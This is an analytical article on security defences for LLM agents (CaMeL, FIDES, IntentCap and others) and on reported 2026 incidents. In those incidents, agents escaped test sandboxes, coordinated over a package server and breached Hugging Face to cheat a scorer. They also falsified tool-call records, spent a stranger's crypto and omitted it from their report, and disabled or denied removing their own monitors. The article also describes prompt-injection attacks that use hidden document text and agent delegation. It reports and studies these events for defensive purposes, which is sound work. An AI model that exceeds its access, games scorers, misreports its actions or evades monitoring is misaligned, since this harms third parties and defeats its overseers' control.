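*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents the third system, IntentCap. Yusheng Zheng also led the work on ActPlane. IntentCap issues a short-lived permission for each action and restricts which source may fill in each part of it. Only the user's request can supply the goal, the destination and any approval. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, the tool's description supplies the form of the call, and the results of earlier steps supply data.

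Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a code repository that the user names. One PDF contains hidden text that names an attacker's repository. A language model drafts the permission, and the hidden text may lead it to allow the attacker's repository. But a separate program checks whether the repository's name appears in the user's request, and blocks the call if it doesn't. The report's contents can still come from the PDFs. In the forged-invoice example, the thief's account would fail the same check because the worker never named it.

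In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo, IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe ones. It also accepted all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. With the distinction between sources removed, so that any source could fill any field, the check accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). This suggests that the check relies mostly on that distinction to refuse unsafe events.

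Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested IntentCap on live attacks or on attackers who try to mislabel a source. IntentCap works best for users who state exactly what they want, because the real printing firm's account would also fail its check if the worker hadn't named it. A user might solve this by authorising the agent to select a value from a particular place, but a forgery in that place could then supply the account.

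### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Suppose a supplier emails the office worker's agent and asks for the payroll file. The supplier can't open the file but the agent can, so if the agent complies, it uses its own access on the supplier's behalf. An ordinary permission check on the file would pass, because the agent is allowed to read it.

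Agents are especially prone to this. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that, by default, an agent acts as a single party with full access to its tools, even after an attacker's text enters its context.

The problem also arises between agents. Ji and colleagues built a household system in which a web-search agent from an outside developer had no access to the door lock. The search agent's hidden prompt instructed it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search, and the smart-lock agent did so. The attack also worked when the search agent was benign and the request was planted in a web page.

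SEAgent addresses this most directly. One of its rules blocks any route from an untrusted agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. The rule stopped the attack on the front door, but that is a single case study. It wouldn't have applied if an administrator had wrongly labelled the search agent as trusted.

IntentCap is also designed to address the problem. An agent that hands over part of a task can pass on only permissions narrower than its own, and a message from another agent can't replace the user's approval. Zheng and colleagues ran 38 checks, some of which involved such handovers. IntentCap blocked all 21 violations and allowed all 17 authorised actions. They didn't test it against an attack like the one on the front door.

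Progent helps when its rules fit the user's task closely. If the worker asked for a summary of the inbox, no rule would allow the agent to send the payroll file, whoever requested it. But Progent's rules don't depend on who asked for a call. If the smart-lock agent's own policy allowed it to open the door, it could still do so for the search agent. Shi and colleagues recommend a single policy for the whole system when all the agents serve one user. In their test of a coordinator and six specialist agents, this stopped more than 95% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded.

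AC4A reduces what a confused deputy can do, because the agent has only the permissions the user granted. Once the agent has a permission, AC4A doesn't distinguish between using it for the user's purpose and using it for an attacker's. Sharma and Grossman say that access control can't prevent prompt injection directly. Uppala's proxy has a similar gap and explicitly excludes cases where one agent delegates to another with wider permissions.

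## CaMeL: permissions that follow the data

Suppose a company lets the office worker's agent read the payroll file and email the printing firm, but doesn't want the payroll to reach the printing firm. Progent's rules can't easily express this, because they refer only to the arguments of the current call. When the agent sends the email, the payroll is just text in the body, and a summary might not share a single phrase with the original. Banning email would make the agent useless, but if email is allowed, an injected prompt can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

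Whether the email is acceptable depends on where its text came from and who may read it. Information-flow control tracks both by labeling each piece of data, passing the label on to anything computed from that data, and checking the labels before a tool uses the data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) brought this idea to agents with CaMeL.

### Two models and an interpreter

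CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the system, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. This model never sees the emails, files or web pages that the agent retrieves. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools. The plan calls the quarantined model like a function, for example to find an address in a message, and stores the answer in a variable.

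An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value. Each label, called a capability, records where the value came from and who may receive it, according to *SPA* (2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy for that tool.

Suppose the worker writes, "Send the July payroll to the bookkeeper. Her address is in Anna's last message." The planning model might produce this (invented) plan:

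```
payroll = read_file("payroll-july.txt")
message = latest_message(sender="Anna")
address = quarantined_model("Find the bookkeeper's address", message)
send_email(to=address, body=payroll)
```

After the third line, the interpreter holds three labelled values.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| payroll | The firm's payroll folder | The worker, the finance director, the bookkeeper |
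| message | Anna's email | The worker, Anna |
| address | Anna's email, through the quarantined model | The worker, Anna |

Now suppose Anna's message quotes a note from a thief, which claims that the bookkeeper has a new address. The quarantined model returns the thief's address. Separating the two models doesn't stop the theft, because the plan still sends exactly one email, as intended. The labels stop it, because the policy for the email tool requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the body. The thief isn't on the payroll's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the address is the real bookkeeper's, the email goes out.

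IntentCap requires the address to come from the worker's own request. This rule would stop the thief even if the list of readers were wrong, but it would also block the real bookkeeper.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026; Shumailov is a co-author of this paper too) divides the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the security policies on every tool call.

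The guarantee therefore assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the labels are correct, and the interpreter tracks them properly. It also depends on the policies, which people write separately for each tool. *SPA* notes that any error or omission in a policy weakens the protection.

A plan can also be too broad to restrict the agent much. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on an AgentDojo task that requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose any tool without leaving the plan, and two attacks succeeded this way.

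The tracking also has gaps. An email that goes out only when an account balance is high reveals something about the balance, and CaMeL blocks it if the condition reads the balance directly. But a plan can first use a branch to record in a variable whether the balance is high. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the branch that changes it runs. If the branch doesn't run, the variable keeps its old value, which can reveal the secret without being marked. An attacker can't normally write the plan, so exploiting this would require the planning model to produce such code itself. That seems unlikely in ordinary use, but it means the guarantee isn't a mathematical proof, and CaMeL's designers have called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

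### Results on AgentDojo

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints results from CaMeL's designers, in which no attacks succeeded in 963 tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded with o4-mini. With o4-mini, the agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the application. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half of the tasks in banking, Slack and the workspace, but only 1.4% in travel.

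Other teams have confirmed that few attacks succeed against CaMeL but found lower task success. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on. With two models, 0.2% and 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 40.7% and 37.0% of tasks under attack. In the same tests, Progent let through 11.5% and 5.4% of attacks, far more than in its designers' own tests, but the agent completed 57.6% and 70.2% of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of CaMeL's code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without attacks. Both papers present competing systems, so their teams had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

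The policies account for part of the loss. When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with policies on, about half as many as with them off. But turning them off let some attacks succeed.

They also counted 97 banking tests, out of 144, in which the attack required a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Planning first was generally enough to defeat these attacks. Labels and policies matter mainly in the other 47, where the plan already includes the call the attacker wants. A near-zero attack success rate on the whole benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that the labels work than it seems.

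CaMeL also needs more computation to run than an ordinary agent. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL's designers acknowledge substantial overhead from repeatedly calling models and generating code, but it gives no figures for tokens or time.

### A plan written before the data

The main objection to CaMeL is that the planning model has to decide what to do before it sees any data. It even has to write code to process a tool's output without knowing what the output looks like. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool, as CaMeL's designers had done.

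Missing formats need to be fixed only once, but unexpected events are harder to handle. Suppose the worker asks the agent to pay a bill online, and the payment page asks for a code that the bank has just emailed. An ordinary agent reads the page and looks in the inbox. CaMeL can do this only if the planning model had already written a branch for such a request.

*Agent-Sentry* cites *AgentDyn* as evidence that CaMeL completes 0% of open-ended tasks, and *AgentDyn* does report this figure. The table shows the share of AgentDyn's 60 tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack. DRIFT is a defence that, like CaMeL, makes an initial plan, but it can approve departures from that plan.

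| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |

CaMeL's attack success rate was also 0%, but that is no achievement for an agent that completed nothing.

*AgentDyn* attributes the result to CaMeL's fixed program. Every task in the benchmark requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction in what it reads. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, which explains how CaMeL can do fairly well on AgentDojo and fail completely on AgentDyn.

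The fixed program may not be the only cause of CaMeL's 0% on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. If the AgentDyn test lacked suitable policies or descriptions of output formats, CaMeL could have failed even where it had a workable plan. The tasks were also chosen to be unpredictable, and an office agent that forwards invoices all day would face fewer such tasks.

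A planning model can prepare for more surprises by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. This extends the approach considerably, but the model still has to write each branch before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

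### FIDES: labels without a full plan

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted. If the agent combines values x and y into z, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

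and z is trusted only if both x and y are. If the worker, the finance director and the bookkeeper may read the payroll, and the worker, the bookkeeper and Anna may read a memo, only the worker and the bookkeeper may read a summary of both.

FIDES enforces two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Some tools have looser versions of these policies. For example, a message to a trusted recipient may contain untrusted text.

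In an ordinary agent, reading one stranger's email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool by name without seeing its contents.

Suppose the worker asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The agent's planning model asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a request, and restricts the answer to yes or no. If the planning model reads a yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable for the calendar tool. An attacker can influence only one bit of what the planning model reads, which is too little to carry an instruction, but can still get a fake meeting added to the calendar.

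The next table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate tests. Costa and colleagues removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
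| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise block, but it still completes far fewer than an unprotected agent. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

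The zeros are partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. A firm wouldn't know this and would have to mark every field an outsider might write to as untrusted, which would probably block more work.

FIDES also protects confidentiality less than its labels might suggest. It controls direct copying of secrets, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

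*AgentDyn* didn't test FIDES, so it's unclear how much letting the agent choose one step at a time would help on open-ended tasks. If the agent has to read an untrusted page in full to know what to do next, the conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on.

### Letting the plan trust some data

Garby and colleagues try to recover lost tasks with an agent called RANDORI. Like CaMeL, it writes a plan before reading untrusted data. The plan can also "endorse" a value, which means treating it as trusted from then on. If the worker asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can read the file, endorse the account number and make the payment. Without endorsement, the policy would block the payment because the number came from an untrusted source. Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that endorsing a value doesn't change who may read it.

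RANDORI completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, as in the forged invoice example. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL and two other systems had trouble with the same few cases, and argue that these show a general limit of information-flow control. The labels identify the file as the source of the account number, but they don't show whether the file is genuine.

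Endorsement also makes security depend partly on a language model again, because the proof doesn't prevent the planning model from endorsing everything. RANDORI still plans in advance, so it addresses the drawbacks of strict policies more than the problem of unexpected situations.

TACIT, another system from 2026, does not use a fixed plan. It lets the agent write code in small pieces as it goes and checks each piece before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reports that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL. With o4-mini, however, CaMeL did better in all four applications. A fixed plan does not seem to hurt performance much on AgentDojo if the planning model is good enough, as one would expect from a benchmark with so few surprises.

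*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop but sends a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted material. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed format, and the original conversation stays trusted. In tests on a security benchmark and simulated office work, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The team tested its own product partly on its own tasks, so these figures aren't comparable with the AgentDojo results. An attack can still make the copy pick a false answer from the permitted ones.

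### Where labels get lost or don't help

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents with policies turned off. One delegated tasks, one read a database and one sent messages. They asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

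The first two agents kept to their plans. But the delegating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the instruction and added the email to its plan. The data reached the attacker even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Turning on confidentiality policies probably wouldn't have helped, because the summary arrived as part of a trusted request.

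Their solution is a protocol that sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success across five models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the protocol. On another benchmark, separate CaMeL agents completed an average of 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected ones, and the protocol lowered completion by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

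Wrong labels are harder to fix because the interpreter can't detect them. If the labels follow the sharing settings and somebody shared the payroll folder with the printing firm by mistake, the firm counts as a permitted reader and the email goes out. Leaving out someone who should have access is safer but more annoying. For example, a new bookkeeper can't receive the payroll until somebody adds them to the list.

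CaMeL and FIDES, like Agent-Sentry, treat whatever the user enters as trusted. If an employee who is about to leave the company asks the agent to delete the customer files, only a separate rule about who may delete them would stop the agent.

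## The 2026 agent breaches: which limits held and who noticed

Most evidence so far comes from benchmarks or from tests that a system's own designers ran. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computers, and the disclosures that followed show how monitoring and limits worked in practice.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two accounts of it are OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover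 OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the main evidence on those subjects is OpenAI's own account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. It also ran the tests without its products' system prompts and automatic reviews of actions. The agents worked in isolated containers with no direct internet connection and installed software through Artifactory, an internal package server.

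The isolation depended on that server, but agents that were supposed to work alone could use it to leave messages for one another. The server also had previously unknown flaws, which agents used to reach the internet on 8 July. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them, along with some flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production workers and copy four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

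Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the answers but believed that the scorer would check how they got them, a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

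Some limits held. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, the agents needed almost two days to reach the internet again. One agent took over a Hugging Face worker and could read details of that machine, but Hugging Face's permissions kept it from reading the stored secrets or seeing more of the system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the benchmarks.

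A limit that stops most agents may not be enough when they share a message board. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, others could read about the method and use it.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, whose anomaly detector uses a language model to sort through security records, noticed the break-in from a combination of signals. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, about two days after its servers first leaked data. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

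This is a success for anomaly detection, although Hugging Face gives no false-positive rate. Unlike the detectors described earlier, Hugging Face's monitoring covered its own servers and had no access to the agents' tool calls. Detection may not have ended the attack alone, because many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

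On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating that alert. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

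OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

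The monitoring detected the activity on 27 June, but the response failed. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, though one likely reason is that a network scan doesn't look alarming during a hacking test. Snowflake had the opposite problem, because most of the sessions it flagged were authorised work that resembled an attack.

### What the logs recorded

OpenAI recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning, and its security tools monitored network and account activity. However, it monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents, not in research tests like these. The records contained the agents' plans, but apparently nobody was checking them as the tests ran.

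OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but the claim covers only one known case, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with it.

A simpler detector that counted unusual requests would probably also have exposed the problem, without anyone reading the agents' reasoning. The part of the package server that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the entries other than messages looked like ordinary use. However, a detector that learned what was normal from recent traffic might have missed the problem, because agents had been posting messages on OpenAI's package servers since May.

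At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one command and the agent ran another. The known cases were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But a detector such as TraceAegis would be judging the recorded command instead of the one the agent ran.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded false outputs. Supplementing the transcript with monitoring from outside the agent's machine would make this kind of deception harder.

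### How long discovery took

Other incidents came to light much more slowly. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

In October, OpenAI published four more cases from June. It had discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). In one, an agent asked to find public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. In another, an agent used cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to buy something it needed for a task. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) says this was test currency and that the agent left the purchase out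 of its report.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter on 20 September.

Each delay in the table is the time from the first known action to the day the developer learned of it. Where only the month is known, the table gives a range or an upper limit.

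| Incident | Action | Developer learned | Delay | Who noticed first | Missing or failed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Up to 120 days | Unclear | Misconfigured test environment |
| OpenAI agents start a message board | 12 May | About 26 May | About 14 days | An OpenAI team | Agents not isolated from one another |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44–74 days | Unclear | Unclear |
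| Stranger's crypto wallet | 26 June | September | 67–96 days | OpenAI | No block on using a wallet the agent had found |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | OpenAI (first alert on 27 June) | Server flaw and a shared credential |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face | Indirect internet access, exposed credentials and flaws at both companies |
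| Agents take over more of OpenAI's servers | 19 July | 19 July | Same day | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Known software flaw and a stolen key that still worked |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | Unclear | Network filter |
| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 6 October for the second | Apparently same day for the second | Unclear | Agents able to change monitoring |

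OpenAI noticed trouble on its own servers within two weeks, but took more than six weeks to notice the Medicare and wallet cases, most likely because a developer's network alarms cover its own machines and not a government portal or a stranger's wallet. In those cases, the developer's record of the agent's actions may be the only evidence it has. Checking whether the agent completed its task isn't enough to detect a breach. When an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government site without authorisation, an automatic grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the access.

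The table is incomplete. *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting Reuters, reports that OpenAI told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The lawsuit's figure is an allegation, not a finding, and the two figures may count different things.

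*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have failed to report or detect much worse cases. It also leaves out most attempts that a sandbox blocked, so it can't show how often agents try to exceed their permissions or how often limits stop them. The detection delays may be misleading too, because OpenAI found some old cases by searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, and the delays for cases it still hasn't found are unknown.

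Late disclosure doesn't necessarily mean late detection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, while OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of it. OpenAI said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a framework.

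### Earlier alarms or narrower access

If OpenAI had copied the packages that the tests needed onto a server with no internet connection, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face by the route they used, even if no one had been watching. This change would probably have made more difference than any other, though the agents might have found another route and could still have exchanged messages. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July, when it blocked the environment's access to the package server and initially denied all outgoing connections.

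Narrower credentials would have helped less on OpenAI's side. After the takeover of the package server, OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, but on 8 July agents started another message board that needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

Credentials mattered more at Hugging Face, where the agents used exposed tokens with permission to upload data. If those tokens had been read-only or expired, the agents would have needed to find others to upload data. It would also have been harder for the agents to spread to other systems if the workers had had access to fewer secrets.

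An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June, and keeping it off until staff understood the message board, would probably have prevented the July attack. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine.

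Detection and access control also depend on each other. Agents stole the package server's signing key on 13 July, and it still worked on 19 July. OpenAI could have cut off that access by replacing the key, but it first had to know about the theft.

Lee and Lee interpret the case as evidence that the boundary OpenAI could enforce held the agents, not the one it intended. That fits the events, provided that we account for flaws in the enforcement software when judging what OpenAI could enforce. A flaw in any server the agent can reach can defeat a rule against internet access.

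### Tests with the safeguards off

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test designed to bring out hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the prompt and program used in its coding product, Codex, could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. It also found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. The reviewer checks each tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs, so it might have prevented some of the damage. OpenAI does not report the reviewer's false alarm rate.

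A hundredfold reduction may still leave some attacks when a company runs many agents. As a rough illustration, if the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, 700 would have become seven. Those seven would probably have achieved less, because the agents relied on one another's discoveries, but even one agent with a working method can do a lot of harm.

The impossible tasks were another unusual feature. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. But impossible tasks also occur in ordinary work, where an office worker could easily give an agent a task with a broken link. The first message board began in May, when an agent in a training run couldn't open a protein database file and asked other agents to upload it. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to get past the network restrictions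 because a spreadsheet task contained links it couldn't open.

### Changes to isolation and monitoring

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and says it is rebuilding its research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster. High-risk tests are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a controlled cache of web content. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services that could be used to bypass these controls.

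To improve monitoring, OpenAI is installing sensors on host machines, adding tripwires, and extending its checks of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If this works as planned, the response would take about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

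Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place largely over a weekend, which suggests that slow weekend response was part of the problem.

During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would normally expect.

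In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and it took that instruction as a reason to turn off the alerts, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitor still saved reports, as Denar.mk's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата* notes, but no longer notified anyone automatically. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed the monitor from a program it was moving and then denied it.

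NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. A more sensitive detector wouldn't have solved the problem on 3 October, because the agent had stopped alerts from reaching the people meant to respond. Keeping the alert settings outside the agent's permissions would have prevented that, whatever its reason for changing them.
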